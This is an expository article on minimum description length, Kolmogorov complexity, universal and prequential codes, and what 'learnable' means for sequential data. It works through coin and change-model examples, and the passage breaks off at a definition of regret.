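# Minimum description length and the information bottleneck as accounts of learning from sequential data

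## Codes, prediction and three meanings of learnable

Minimum description length and the information bottleneck are two theories that treat learning as a kind of data compression. Jorma Rissanen proposed the minimum description length principle in 1978. Under this principle, the best explanation is the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the explanation and then the data with its help. Naftali Tishby and two colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to compress one variable while keeping its information about another. Statisticians use description length to choose between models, and machine-learning researchers have used both ideas to try to explain why neural networks work on data outside their training set.

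Both accounts rest on the claim that the more a learner can compress a stream of data, such as text or a series of temperature readings, the more it has learned about that stream. Grünwald (2004) illustrates this in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with strings of 10,000 binary digits. A string that repeats 0001 throughout has an obvious pattern, and a one-line program can print it. A record of fair coin tosses has no pattern, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the record can print it. A string with four times as many 0s as 1s, in otherwise random order, lies in between and can be compressed by a fixed fraction.

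### Codes are probabilities

A code gives each possible message its own binary string, the codeword. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver always knows where each codeword ends. For example, if the letters a, b and c have the codewords 0, 10 and 11, the string 01011 can only mean abc. If c had the codeword 01 instead, 010 could mean either ab or ca.

Short codewords are scarce, and Kraft's inequality measures how scarce. A prefix code with codeword lengths L(x) exists exactly when

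Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all messages x. The reason is a matter of space. A codeword of length L uses up a share 2^(−L) of all long binary strings, namely those that begin with it, and since no two codewords can share a string, the shares cannot add up to more than the whole. Conversely, anyone whose chosen lengths fit the budget can build the code by handing out free strings, shortest first. The code 0, 10, 11 spends 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, so it has no room for a fourth letter. Lengths of 1, 1 and 2 would need 5/4, and no such code exists.

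Every prefix code with lengths L(x) defines a probability for each message, 2^(−L(x)), because these numbers are non-negative and sum to at most 1. Conversely, every probability distribution P defines a code with lengths −log P(x), rounded up, where all logarithms are base 2. Rounding adds less than one bit for a whole sequence if the sender encodes it as a single message, and the theory ignores it. A probability model is therefore a code, and the code length of some data under the model is −log P(data). When P is a forecast made before the outcome, this code length is also called log loss. A forecaster who gave probability 1/8 to what then happened has a log loss of 3 bits. Grünwald insists that using a code does not commit anyone to the belief that its distribution produced the data, since the data may not have come from any distribution.

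The sender and receiver must fix the code before they see the data. Otherwise they could assign the codeword 1 to whatever sequence they observed and call it compressed. A code fixed in advance can shorten only a small fraction of sequences by many bits. There are 2^n binary sequences of length n but fewer than 2^(n−k) descriptions shorter than n − k bits, so the chance of saving more than k bits on n fair coin flips is below 2^(−k). For 20 bits, that is less than one in a million.

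### Entropy and its relatives

The average code length under the true distribution is the entropy, H = −Σ p log p. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) gives the example of a source that emits four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 7/4 bits per letter, and the code 0, 10, 110, 111 has exactly that average length. A coin that lands 1 a fifth of the time has an entropy of 0.72 bits per toss, so the lopsided string above shrinks from 10,000 bits to roughly 7,200.

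Someone who assumes the four letters are equally likely uses 2 bits for each. The wasted quarter-bit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), which is the average number of extra bits needed when the data come from P but the code is based on Q. It is never negative and is zero only if P and Q agree. Log loss therefore rewards honest forecasts, because on average no forecast beats the true probabilities.

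Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from seeing Y, where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains. Shannon imagines a line that carries random binary digits and flips one in a hundred. The receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and this uncertainty amounts to 0.081 bits per digit, so the mutual information between input and output is 0.919 bits per digit. The figure is not 0.99, the fraction of digits that arrive correctly, because by that measure a line that delivers pure noise would transmit half a bit per digit, since half its digits are right by chance.

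For sequences the central fact is the chain rule of probability. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of each symbol given those before it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum, so the code length of the sequence is exactly the sum of its next-step log losses. Predicting a stream one step at a time and compressing it are therefore the same task with the same score. For example, if a forecaster gives the three symbols that actually occur probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 in turn, the losses are 1, 2 and 1 bits, and the whole sequence has probability 1/16 and code length 4 bits.

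The entropy rate is the long-run average of this score per symbol for a forecaster who knows the source and remembers the whole past. Shannon proved that, for the sources he considered, two quantities fall towards it: the entropy of a block divided by its length, as the block gets longer, and the entropy of the next symbol given the preceding ones, as more of them are known. The second is never further from the limit than the first. One of his toy sources shows the effect of memory. In it, a is followed by b with probability 1/3 or c with probability 2/3, and b and c are always followed by a. Letter frequencies alone give an entropy of 1.46 bits. Knowing the previous letter makes half the symbols certain and reduces the entropy to 0.46 bits, which is the entropy rate. The difference, exactly one bit, is the mutual information between neighbouring letters. For English, Shannon estimated the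 redundancy at about half, counting only structure that spans up to about eight letters.

### What "learnable" can mean

With these tools it is possible to separate three properties that the word "learnable" tends to run together.

Predictability is a property of the stream that covers how low the best possible forecaster's loss can go and how much of the reduction comes from using the past. Morawski, Després and Rehm (2025), in *How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data*, give the example of guessing what a colleague will bring for lunch. If the colleague picks from a cookbook at random, no method beats chance. If the meals follow a fixed rotation, a good method can get every one right. Habits that depend on the weather and earlier meals fall in between. Under log loss, the lowest achievable loss is the entropy rate, and predictive information measures how much information the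 past contains about the future. In practice, these measures help distinguish a bad model from a stream that no model can predict well. Morawski and colleagues point to a standard exchange-rate dataset on which newer forecasting models no longer improve results, and suspect that the data limit further improvement. A plateau alone is weak evidence for this, since all the models may share the same weakness.

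A class, or set of predictors, is learnable if a learner can come close to the best predictor in the set, however good or bad that predictor is. Dawid and Tewari (2020), in *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes*, set out the standard definitions. For independent examples from an unknown distribution, a class is learnable if some learning rule has an expected loss that approaches the lowest in the class as the sample grows, with a single guarantee that holds for every distribution. The online definition does not use probability. The learner predicts each item from the earlier ones, and for any sequence, its average excess loss over the best fixed predictor chosen in hindsight (its regret per item) must go to zero.

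The online requirement is much harder to meet. Threshold rules, which label a number 1 if it exceeds some cut-off and 0 otherwise, are easy to learn from independent examples, because the sample soon narrows the cut-off to a region where few new numbers fall. But if an opponent chooses the numbers, the learner can be wrong every time, even though some threshold agrees with every label. The opponent picks a number in the middle of the interval where the cut-off may still lie, waits for the learner's guess, declares the opposite label, and repeats this in the half that remains. Guessing at random only reduces the errors to half on average.

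Generalisation is a property of a learner together with its data. A learner generalises when its performance on seen data carries over to unseen data, so that the generalisation gap is small. For independent examples with yes-or-no labels, this is closely tied to the learnability of the class. Dawid and Tewari recount that such a class is learnable exactly when sample averages converge to true averages uniformly over its members. That equivalence is probably why people so often use one word for both generalisation and learnability.

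Three streams of binary digits show how the meanings differ. Suppose the class consists of biased coins, forecasters that always give the digit 1 the same probability. The learner uses Laplace's rule, which adds one to the count of each digit seen so far and uses the resulting proportions as probabilities for the next digit. On any sequence of n digits, the learner's code is at most log₂(n + 1) bits longer than that of the best biased coin, or about 10 bits for a thousand digits.

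Fair coin flips are unpredictable, so no predictor can have an expected loss below one bit per flip. The class of coins is still learnable, because the learner soon predicts about as well as the best coin in the class. Its performance also carries over to new data, since it loses about one bit per flip on old and new flips alike. This would not hold for a richer class with one predictor for every possible sequence, because the learner can then pick a predictor that fits the past perfectly but is right about future flips only half the time.

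A constant sequence whose digit the learner does not know beforehand is learnable in all three senses. The first symbol determines the rest. Laplace's rule gives a thousand 0s the probability 1/2 · 2/3 · … · 1000/1001 = 1/1001, a code length of just under 10 bits, compared with zero for the best coin. The forecast that fits the first thousand digits also fits the next thousand.

Suppose that the encrypted message is a long English text and that the cipher stretches a secret 128-bit key to cover it. The key adds at most 128 bits of uncertainty, so the entropy rate of the ciphertext is that of the English underneath, well below one bit per digit. By this definition the stream is predictable. Yet a forecaster with an ordinary computer and no key does no better than on coin flips, because no feasible search can find the regularities in a good cipher's output. Whether the class is learnable depends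 on the class. Laplace's rule still predicts nearly as well as the best of the biased coins. In a class with one predictor per key, a forecaster who averages over all 2^128 predictors would lose at most 128 bits to the best one, but no machine can compute that average. The coin learner does generalise well, since its poor score on the digits it has seen is an accurate guide to its score on the rest.

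Shannon had noticed the underlying difficulty in the digits of π. Their entropy is zero because a machine at the receiving end could compute them, but where that is impractical, an engineer may as well treat them as random. Entropy does not account for how much computation is needed. If the key were truly random and as long as the message, the ciphertext would be as random as a series of fair coin flips, and no amount of computation would help predict it.

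### Dependent data that arrive once

Much of learning theory assumes independent examples. Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, recall that in 1997 the textbook author Vidyasagar still listed the extension to dependent data as a major open problem. When examples are independent, their order doesn't matter, and each is a new draw from the distribution the learner will face later. A stream is a single long draw from a process. Neighbouring items share much of their information, and the learner cannot rerun the process to get another sample.

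The usual fix is to assume mixing, meaning that the influence of the past fades. Agarwal and Duchi (2011), in *The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data*, measure the remaining influence by the distance between the distribution of an item k steps ahead, given everything so far, and the long-run distribution. If that distance shrinks to zero as k grows, an item far enough ahead is almost as good as an independent one. They evaluate a learner on the continuation of the stream it learned from. When the distance shrinks exponentially and the loss is convex and does not change too steeply, they prove that the excess loss falls roughly as log n/√n, close to the rate for independent data.

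Their theorem also requires the learner to be stable, meaning that it changes its predictor by smaller and smaller steps. Low regret alone is not enough. For example, suppose each digit in a binary stream repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. A learner that always predicts a repeat is wrong a tenth of the time, while the best fixed guess is wrong about half the time, so the learner's regret is hugely negative. But if its current guess is frozen, that guess is right only 55% of the time ten steps later. The learner did well because it kept changing its guess to follow the stream, and no single predictor it used would have done as well if kept fixed.

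Without mixing, even the target of learning can depend on chance. Dawid and Tewari describe readings that all contain the same random offset, fixed once at the start, as with a thermometer that always reads too high by the same amount. A learner that fits the readings converges on the true curve plus the offset, which correctly predicts this thermometer's readings but not those of a thermometer with a different offset. So for a stream, "unseen data" has to mean the future of the same stream, unless someone specifies otherwise.

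Dawid and Tewari prove that, for yes-or-no labels, a class is learnable under every possible process exactly when it is learnable online. Thresholds fail this strict condition, and their worst-case excess error stays at 1/8 or more however long the sequence. The result is the same whether the learner can see the whole sequence before choosing a predictor or must make each prediction using only the past. Choosing the predictor that best fits the data seen is sufficient in the first setting but can fail in the second. In both settings, the score covers only the sequence up to the present, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about later data.

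One advantage of scoring predictions in order is that the learner needs no held-out test set, because it predicts each item before learning from it. By the chain rule of probability, the log losses on these predictions add up to a code length for the whole stream, including the losses from the start, when the learner knew nothing.

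## Rissanen's minimum description length principle

All the code lengths so far have depended on a probability model chosen beforehand. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a measure that almost removes this dependence, because it admits every description a computer can decode. No algorithm can compute it, and Rissanen's principle is an attempt to make the idea usable.

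### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. A string that repeats 0001 has low complexity, while a typical record of coin flips has a complexity about equal to its length.

The complexity of a string depends on the programming language, but its complexities in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the string is. Grünwald (2007) explains in *The Minimum Description Length Principle* that if a compiler from language A to language B takes c bits, then any program in A also works in B with c extra bits.

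That constant may not matter for a string of a million symbols, but it can exceed the length of a string of a hundred. For any given string, one can even design a language in which a one-digit program prints it. The other obstacle is that no program can compute the complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That short program would itself be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity.

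Solomonoff also turned the idea into a method of prediction that averages the forecasts of all computable models, halving a model's weight for every extra bit in its description. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) restates the guarantee he published in 1978. The error at each step is the sum of the squared differences between the true and forecast probabilities of the next symbol. If the source has a description of K bits, the expected total error over the whole infinite stream is at most K · ln 2, or about 0.7K. A learner with this property would eventually predict any computable source well, but nobody can run it.

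### Rissanen's computable version

Rissanen, an information theorist at IBM, knew Kolmogorov's work but not Solomonoff's when he published his principle in 1978. He replaced the set of all programs with a class of probability models small enough to search. The method therefore misses any regularity that no model in the class captures. For example, a code based on biased-coin models uses about one bit for each binary digit of π, although a short program can print them all.

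He also rejected the usual aim of statistics. In his foreword to Grünwald's book, he wrote that the objective is to find a good explanation of the data, not to estimate a "true" mechanism behind them. Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998) explain in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling* that statisticians normally assume their data are a sample from some population, an assumption they cannot verify. A code does not require that assumption and is judged by how many bits it needs for the observed sequence.

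This position has a limit when the goal is prediction. Grünwald accepts that a short code for past data justifies forecasts only if we assume that future data share at least some of the same regularities. But he denies that the principle assumes a simple world. With few data, a simple but wrong model can predict better than the best-fitting member of a rich class that contains the truth, because the rich class is flexible enough to fit the noise.

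### Two-part codes

A sequence of 100 binary symbols can illustrate the principle. Fifty of the symbols are ones, and only 10 of the 99 pairs of neighbouring symbols differ, so the sequence consists of eleven runs with an average length of about nine. Three classes of model could describe it. The first contains only the fair coin. The second contains all biased coins, with the probability of a 1 as its parameter. The third, the "change class", has as its parameter the probability that a symbol differs from the one before it, and treats the first symbol as a fair coin flip.

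The fair coin gives every sequence of this length the probability 2^(−100), so it needs exactly 100 bits.

For the other two classes Rissanen's original method was the two-part code. The sender first states a model H, which takes L(H) bits, and then the data D with its help, which takes L(D|H) = −log P(D|H) bits. The best model is the one that minimizes

L(H) + L(D|H).

Describing a model with many finely specified parameters takes more bits, and so does encoding the data with a model that fits badly, so the total description length penalizes both.

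The best-fitting parameter in the change class is 10/99. Encoding the data with that model takes 3.31 bits for each of the 10 changes and 0.15 bits for each of the 89 repeats. With one bit for the first symbol, the data part comes to 47.7 bits. The best fit in the biased-coin class is the fair coin, so the data part there is still 100 bits.

The sender must also state the parameter. The number of changes can be anything from 0 to 99, and naming one of 100 values takes 6.6 bits, which brings the total to 54.4 bits. If the sender and receiver instead agree on a coarser list of ten values, 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, naming one takes 3.3 bits. Encoding the data with the best value on the list, 15%, takes 1.5 bits more than with 10/99, but the total still falls to 52.6 bits.

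The method's weakness is that it does not fix L(H). Someone who reserved a one-bit codeword for a 10% chance of change would need only 48.7 bits. Someone whose code assigned a 60-bit codeword to every value below one half would need almost 108 bits to use the change model, and would conclude that the fair coin explains the sequence better. In his early papers, Rissanen limited this freedom by implicitly choosing the parameter code that minimizes the total length in the worst case.

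Two-part codes also waste bits. Once the sender has stated that there are 10 changes, sequences with 9 or 11 are impossible, but the data part still reserves codewords for them. There are about 1.6 × 10^13 ways to place 10 changes among 99 positions, so identifying one takes 43.8 bits instead of 46.7, which reduces the total from 54.4 bits to 51.5. Kolmogorov had proposed the same division for programs, in which the first part describes a set of strings and the second gives the position of the data in that set.

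### Normalised maximum likelihood

In the 1980s Rissanen moved to codes that describe the data in one part, without stating a parameter. The aim is a universal code, a single code that compresses every sequence nearly as well as the best member of the class chosen in hindsight. The difference in code length is called the regret.

The ideal would be to give each sequence x the probability P_θ̂(x)(x), where θ̂(x) is the parameter value that fits x best. But these maximized probabilities add up to more than 1, so by Kraft's inequality no code has the corresponding lengths. The information theorist Yuri Shtarkov showed in 1987 that the best remedy is to divide by their sum:

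P_NML(x) = P_θ̂(x)(x) / C, where C = Σ P_θ̂(y)(y) over all sequences y of the same length.

The normalised maximum likelihood code takes the highest probability that any model in the class gives each sequence and divides it by the sum of these probabilities over all sequences of the same length. For two tosses of a coin of unknown bias, the highest probability is 1 for 00 and 11, since a coin that always lands the same way fits them perfectly, and 1/4 for 01 and 10. These sum to 2.5, so the code assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 to 00, 01, 10 and 11.

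The normalized maximum likelihood code has regret log C on every sequence, where C is its normalizing constant. No other code has a smaller worst-case regret, because any different distribution must give at least one sequence less probability, and its regret on that sequence exceeds log C. The guarantee holds for each sequence, whatever produced it, as Rissanen's philosophy requires.

The length of this code is the stochastic complexity of the data relative to the class:

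−log P_NML(x) = −log P_θ̂(x)(x) + log C.

Barron and colleagues call the second term the parametric complexity. It depends on the model class and the length of the data, but not on the data themselves.

For 100 tosses of a biased coin the sum runs over the possible numbers of ones, k:

C = Σ (100 choose k) · (k/100)^k · (1 − k/100)^(100−k) ≈ 13.2.

For the biased coins, the parametric complexity is log₂ 13.2 ≈ 3.7 bits and the total code length is 103.7 bits. For the change class, the same sum over 99 neighbouring pairs is about 13.1. Its logarithm is again about 3.7 bits, and the total code length is 51.5 bits. The table compares the codes.

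| Code | Biased coins | Change class |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, one codeword for every possible count | 106.7 bits | 54.4 bits |
| Two parts, ten agreed parameter values | 104.0 bits | 52.6 bits |
| Normalised maximum likelihood | 103.7 bits | 51.5 bits |

All three codes rank the classes in the same order. The biased coins need more than the fair coin's 100 bits, because their extra parameter adds bits without improving the fit. The change class saves 48.5 bits, and the chance that this code would save that much on fair coin flips is less than one in 200 trillion. Stating which of the three classes the sender uses would add the same 1.6 bits to each total and leave the order unchanged.

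A richer class can give a longer code than a simpler one. Suppose the richer class has separate probabilities for a change from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. Five of the ten changes go each way, so the second parameter improves the fit by only about a thousandth of a bit. If both classes predict with Laplace's rule, the richer one needs 54.2 bits and the simpler one 51.5.

Grünwald interprets C as the number of models in the class that can be distinguished using data of the given length. For example, 100 tosses are enough to distinguish about 13 coins. This makes parametric complexity a finer measure than the number of parameters. Grünwald illustrates this with two psychophysical laws that relate the physical intensity of a stimulus to its perceived strength: Stevens's law, y = a·x^b, and Fechner's law, y = a·ln(x + b). Both have two parameters, but Stevens's law can fit many more patterns of data,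 so it is more complex and has to fit the data better to be selected.

### What a parameter costs

For large samples the cost of a parameter has a simple form, which follows from the trade-off in the two-part code. Near the best-fitting value, a parameter that is off by δ lengthens the data part by an amount proportional to n·δ², where n is the number of observations. If the agreed values lie a distance ε apart, naming one takes about log(1/ε) bits and the misfit costs around n·ε² bits. Halving ε adds one bit to the name, which is worthwhile only as long as the misfit is larger than a bit or so. The best spacing is therefore about 1/√n, and the name costs log √n = ½ log n bits. With k parameters the total code length is

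−log P_θ̂(x)(x) + (k/2) log n + a constant.

Each parameter takes one more bit to encode whenever the amount of data quadruples. For 100 observations, ½ log₂ n is 3.3 bits, and the constant accounts for the remaining 0.4 bits in the example.

Grünwald and Roos (2020), in *Minimum description length revisited*, give the constant for the normalised maximum likelihood code. For well-behaved classes,

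log C ≈ (k/2) log(n/2π) + log ∫ √det I(θ) dθ.

Here I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution changes with the parameter, so the integral measures the size of the class in terms of distinguishable models. For biased coins the integral is π, and the formula gives 3.65 bits for 100 tosses, close to the exact 3.72.

Rissanen proved that when the data come from a member of the class, no code can have an average excess length much below (k/2) log n, except for a set of parameter values whose volume shrinks to zero as n grows. The exception is necessary because a code designed for a 10% chance of change has no excess length when the chance is in fact 10%. Barron and colleagues describe the result as a generalization of Shannon's coding theorem that adds the parameter term to the entropy as a second unavoidable part of the code length.

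Other universal codes have the same leading term. The Bayesian mixture, for example, averages the probabilities that all members of the class give to the sequence, weighted by a prior. With Jeffreys' prior, proportional to √det I(θ), it needs 103.7 bits for the biased coins and 51.4 for the change class, almost the same as normalised maximum likelihood. These alternatives matter in practice because Shtarkov's sum requires the length of the data in advance, which a learner on an open-ended stream does not know. Prequential codes, which re-estimate the parameter after every symbol, do not require it.

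A more serious difficulty is that the sum is infinite for many common classes. One example is the class of models for measurements with normally distributed noise around an unknown mean. Wherever the data lie on the number line, some model in the class is centred on them, so the class contains infinitely many distinguishable models and the sum cannot be used as a divisor. Restricting the mean to an interval makes the sum finite, but the analyst must then choose the interval's endpoints.

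### Guarantees for sequences

The results so far concern code length. To assess the quality of predictions, theorists usually do assume a true distribution, as a test of the method. In a basic version of this test, a member of one of the competing classes generates the data. Barron and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions, the probability that the method selects the right class tends to 1 as the sample grows.

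Poland and Hutter study two-part codes for prediction on a stream. They assume a countable list of models that includes the true distribution, and no independence between observations. Each model has a weight w = 2^(−L), where L is the length of its codeword. The learner predicts the next symbol by comparing the shortest two-part descriptions of the possible continuations. Poland and Hutter prove that its total expected squared error, over the whole infinite stream, is at most

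1/w + ln(1/w),

where w is the weight of the true model. The predictions therefore converge to the true probabilities.

For a Bayesian mixture of the same models, the bound is ln(1/w) alone. With ten equally weighted parameter values, as in the example, the bound is 12.3 for MDL and 2.3 for the mixture. If the true model takes 20 bits to state, the bounds are about a million and about 14.

A simple case shows that the gap is real. Suppose the true sequence consists of ones forever, and the list also contains N − 1 rivals that each start with a different number of ones and then continue with zeros forever. All N models have equal weight. At each of the first N − 1 steps, exactly one surviving model predicts a 0 and the rest predict a 1. The two-part learner uses only the shortest description of each continuation. These are equally short, so it gives both symbols probability 1/2, and its total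 error is (N − 1)/2. The mixture counts all the surviving models, so it gives the 0 very little probability until few rivals are left, and its total error stays below 1.3 however large N is.

How much this matters depends on the class. Poland and Hutter also construct a list of biased coins for which the total error grows in proportion to 1/w, but the error at each step falls roughly as 1/n for a very long time, which they consider tolerable. They add that the bound can be exponentially smaller for classes with suitable regularity. Choosing one model and forecasting with it, roughly as people do when they train a neural network with a penalty on complexity, has a similar guarantee with a larger constant. Predicting from the single best explanation can therefore be much less accurate than averaging over explanations, although in well-behaved classes it often is not.

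*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) proves a stronger form of convergence for any countable class of models that contains the true distribution. At each moment the learner selects the model that gives the shortest two-part description of the data so far and uses it to forecast the entire future. With probability 1, the largest difference between the forecast and true probabilities of any future event goes to zero. The theorem does not require independence, mixing or stationarity, so it applies even when an early random event affects all later data, as in readings from a thermometer with a fixed random offset.

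The learner may never settle on the true model. For example, one candidate model may be a coin with a fixed bias, and another a coin whose bias approaches the same value, alternating above and below it. The learner may switch between them forever, but this does no harm because their forecasts converge.

The theorem does not bound how long convergence takes, and Hutter explains that no bound based on the model's place in the list is possible. Suppose the simplest model predicts ones forever, and the true one predicts n ones followed by zeros. The learner is wrong about the distant future until the first zero appears, and n can be arbitrarily large. The result does not conflict with Dawid and Tewari's finding that even simple threshold rules are not learnable under every process, because they require a guarantee that holds uniformly after a given number of observations, while Hutter's holds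 only in the limit.

Both theorems also require the true distribution to be in the class, which Rissanen declined to assume. Under misspecification, when no model in the class is true, two-part and Bayesian methods can both predict badly.

### Whether the code is a disguised prior

Critics object that the choice of code brings in prior beliefs under another name, and the mathematics largely supports them. By Kraft's inequality, codeword lengths L(H) define weights 2^(−L(H)). Minimising L(H) + L(D|H) maximises the weight times the probability of the data, so it selects the model that a Bayesian using those weights as a prior would find most probable. Even the normalised maximum likelihood code, which seems to favour no parameter value, behaves for large samples like a mixture with Jeffreys' prior.

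Grünwald and Roos reply that the weights have a different meaning. They replace the prior with a luckiness function v(θ), a non-negative function that multiplies P_θ(x) in the numerator of the normalised maximum likelihood formula and in each term of the sum in the denominator. It need not add up to 1, and a suitable choice makes the sum finite for classes such as the normal distributions with unknown mean. Choosing a large v(θ) means hoping to do well early if the data happen to suit θ, without implying a belief that θ is likely.

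Their example is a regression with many candidate variables, only some of which may help to predict the outcome. A natural code first encodes the number of variables in the model and then which ones they are. With 100 candidates, encoding the choice takes 18.9 bits for a model with 2 variables and 103 bits for one with 50. A statistician can use this code while expecting that most of the variables matter a little and that a large model will be selected once there are enough data. The statistician gives small models short codewords only in the hope that a few variables will predict reasonably well in the meantime. A Bayesian who assigned the same prior weights would be asserting that small models are probably right, or at least that acting as if they were is the best policy.

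The analyst can also calculate how many bits such a preference gains or loses on every possible data set. Suppose that, in the 100-symbol example, the analyst gives half the total probability to the model with a 10% chance of change and the other half to the normalised maximum likelihood code for the change class. The combined code is 2.8 bits shorter than the normalised code alone on the observed sequence, and at most 1 bit longer on any other sequence. Grünwald relies on this kind of calculation when he concedes that luckiness functions bring some subjectivity back into the method.

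The reply addresses the charge that the method requires beliefs about what is true, but not the charge that its conclusions depend on the analyst's choices. When the worst-case regret is finite, Grünwald and Roos can recommend a constant v as the default, because it minimizes that regret. When it is infinite, the analyst has to choose v, and in every case the analyst has to choose the classes. An analyst who considered only coins would have found that the fair coin gives the shortest description of the 100 symbols, and the calculation would not have revealed that a description half as long exists.

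## Prequential coding and online learning

A learner on an open-ended stream must choose a parameter before all the data arrive, and the length of the stream is unknown in advance. The learner can still predict each item from the earlier ones, and the summed log loss of these predictions is the prequential code length.

### Judging a method by its forecasts

The statistician Philip Dawid coined "prequential" from "predictive" and "sequential". *Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984) proposed judging a statistical method by the forecasts it makes as the data arrive. In *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, Dawid describes a forecaster who sees the first i observations, forecasts the next one, sees the outcome and then repeats the process. The whole series of forecasts is compared with the outcomes only at the end. A model with unknown parameters can be used to make these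 forecasts by re-estimating the parameters after every observation.

*Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk, 1999) states the weak prequential principle, under which an assessment of a forecaster may depend only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes that occurred. This excludes some natural-looking tests. Suppose a forecaster uses a full probability model of daily rain, and a critic compares the number of wet days in June with the number the model predicted on 1 June. This comparison is not allowed because the prediction averages over weather that never happened, so two models could issue identical forecasts on every actual day and still predict different numbers of wet days.

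Calibration is a test that satisfies the rule. For daily rain forecasts, it requires the average forecast probability to approach the frequency of rain. A forecaster who knows the true distribution passes with probability 1, whatever that distribution is, so failure is evidence against the forecasts. Passing is weaker evidence in their favor, because a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated if wet and dry days alternate. Dawid and Vovk therefore also apply the test to subsequences that can be selected in advance, such as every second day, where this forecaster fails.

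Forecasts can also be tested by betting. A gambler starts with £1 and bets at the odds set by the forecaster's distribution p, using a rival distribution q to choose the bets. The right bets multiply the gambler's money by q(x)/p(x) when the outcome is x. After the whole sequence, the gambler's money in pounds equals the probability of the sequence under q divided by its probability under p. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the number of bits by which q's code is shorter than p's, so the money doubles for each bit saved. Forecasts are bad if they let a gambler's money grow without limit.

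Because no observation contributes to its own forecast, a method cannot score well by memorising. Cross-validation, which repeatedly hides part of the data and predicts it from the rest, has the same advantage, but it lets two observations each help to predict the other. *Prequential Analysis*, the abstract of a tutorial by Dawid, points out that this cannot happen when each forecast uses only earlier observations, and recommends the prequential approach even for data without a natural order.

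### A code that sends no parameters

Rissanen developed the same procedure as a coding method, also in 1984. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a learning rule and a first forecast. The sender encodes the first item with a code based on this forecast, and the receiver decodes it. Both then apply the learning rule to that item, which gives them the same second forecast, and they repeat these steps for each remaining item. The sender never transmits a parameter, because the receiver can compute every estimate from the items already decoded.

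For binary symbols, a standard choice is the rule that the information theorists Krichevsky and Trofimov published in 1981. After t symbols, of which n₁ were 1s, the forecast is

P(next symbol is 1) = (n₁ + ½) / (t + 1).

It works like Laplace's rule but adds one half to each count instead of one. The table follows it through the sequence 0010.

| Symbol | Probability given to it | Log loss | Interval after coding |
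|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 bits | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 0.42 bits | 0 to 0.375 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 2.58 bits | 0.3125 to 0.375 |
| 0 | 5/8 | 0.68 bits | 0.3125 to 0.3516 |

The losses add up to 4.68 bits, and the four probabilities multiply to 5/128. The last column shows how arithmetic coding turns the forecasts into a codeword. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1. For each symbol, the sender divides the current interval in proportion to the forecast, with the share for 0 at the bottom, and keeps the part that belongs to the symbol that occurred. The final interval is 5/128 wide. Every binary fraction that begins with 0.01010 lies inside it, so the sender transmits the five bits 01010. The receiver finds that this number is in the lower half of the first interval and decodes a 0. The receiver then raises the probability of another 0 to 3/4, finds that the number is also below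 0.375, and decodes a second 0. The receiver decodes the remaining two symbols in the same way.

The added halves are necessary because a learner using the plain frequency of 1s has no forecast for the first symbol, as De Rooij (2008) points out in *Minimum Description Length Model Selection*. After one 0, it assigns a 1 zero probability, so encoding the first 1 would take infinitely many bits. Roos (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Modeling*, describes the added amounts as imaginary observations. Large amounts make the learner slow to follow the data, and very small ones make its forecasts risky.

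The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule can also encode the string of 100 symbols with fifty 1s and ten changes. It needs 103.7 bits if it forecasts the symbols themselves, but only 51.4 bits if it forecasts whether each symbol differs from the one before. If the first run is nine symbols long, for example, the first symbol takes one bit and the eight repeats together take 2.3 bits. The rule then assigns a probability of 1/18 to a change, so the first change takes 4.2 bits. Near the end of the string, it assigns a probability of about 0.89 to a repeat, and each repeat takes about 0.16 bits. The total is the same whatever the order of the changes and repeats, because the product of the forecasts depends only on how many there are of each. A gambler who started with £1 and divided all their money between the two possible symbols according to these forecasts, at even odds each time, would finish with more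 than £400 trillion.

The best model in the change class, chosen in hindsight, needs 47.7 bits. The learner needs more because it has little data to estimate from when it makes its early forecasts. After t symbols the estimate is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√t, and the extra loss grows with the square of the error, so it comes to about 0.72/t bits for the next symbol. Over n symbols this adds up to about ½ log n bits, the same number needed to state a parameter in a two-part code. Barron and colleagues give a more exact result: under suitable conditions, predictive, mixture and normalised maximum likelihood codes all reach the stochastic complexity, with differences that vanish as the data grow.

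Those conditions matter for learners that insert the latest estimate into the model. De Rooij shows that such a code has the usual regret if the source belongs to the model class, but can behave differently otherwise. These codes also did significantly worse than the other universal codes in his model-selection experiments. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule avoids this problem for coins because it is exactly a Bayesian mixture with Jeffreys' prior, and its guarantee holds for every sequence.

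### Regret on individual sequences

The regret of a learner with forecasts p̂₁, p̂₂, … on the sequence x₁, …, xₙ, relative to a class of predictors p_θ, is

R(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ −log p̂ₜ(xₜ) − min_θ Σ −log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

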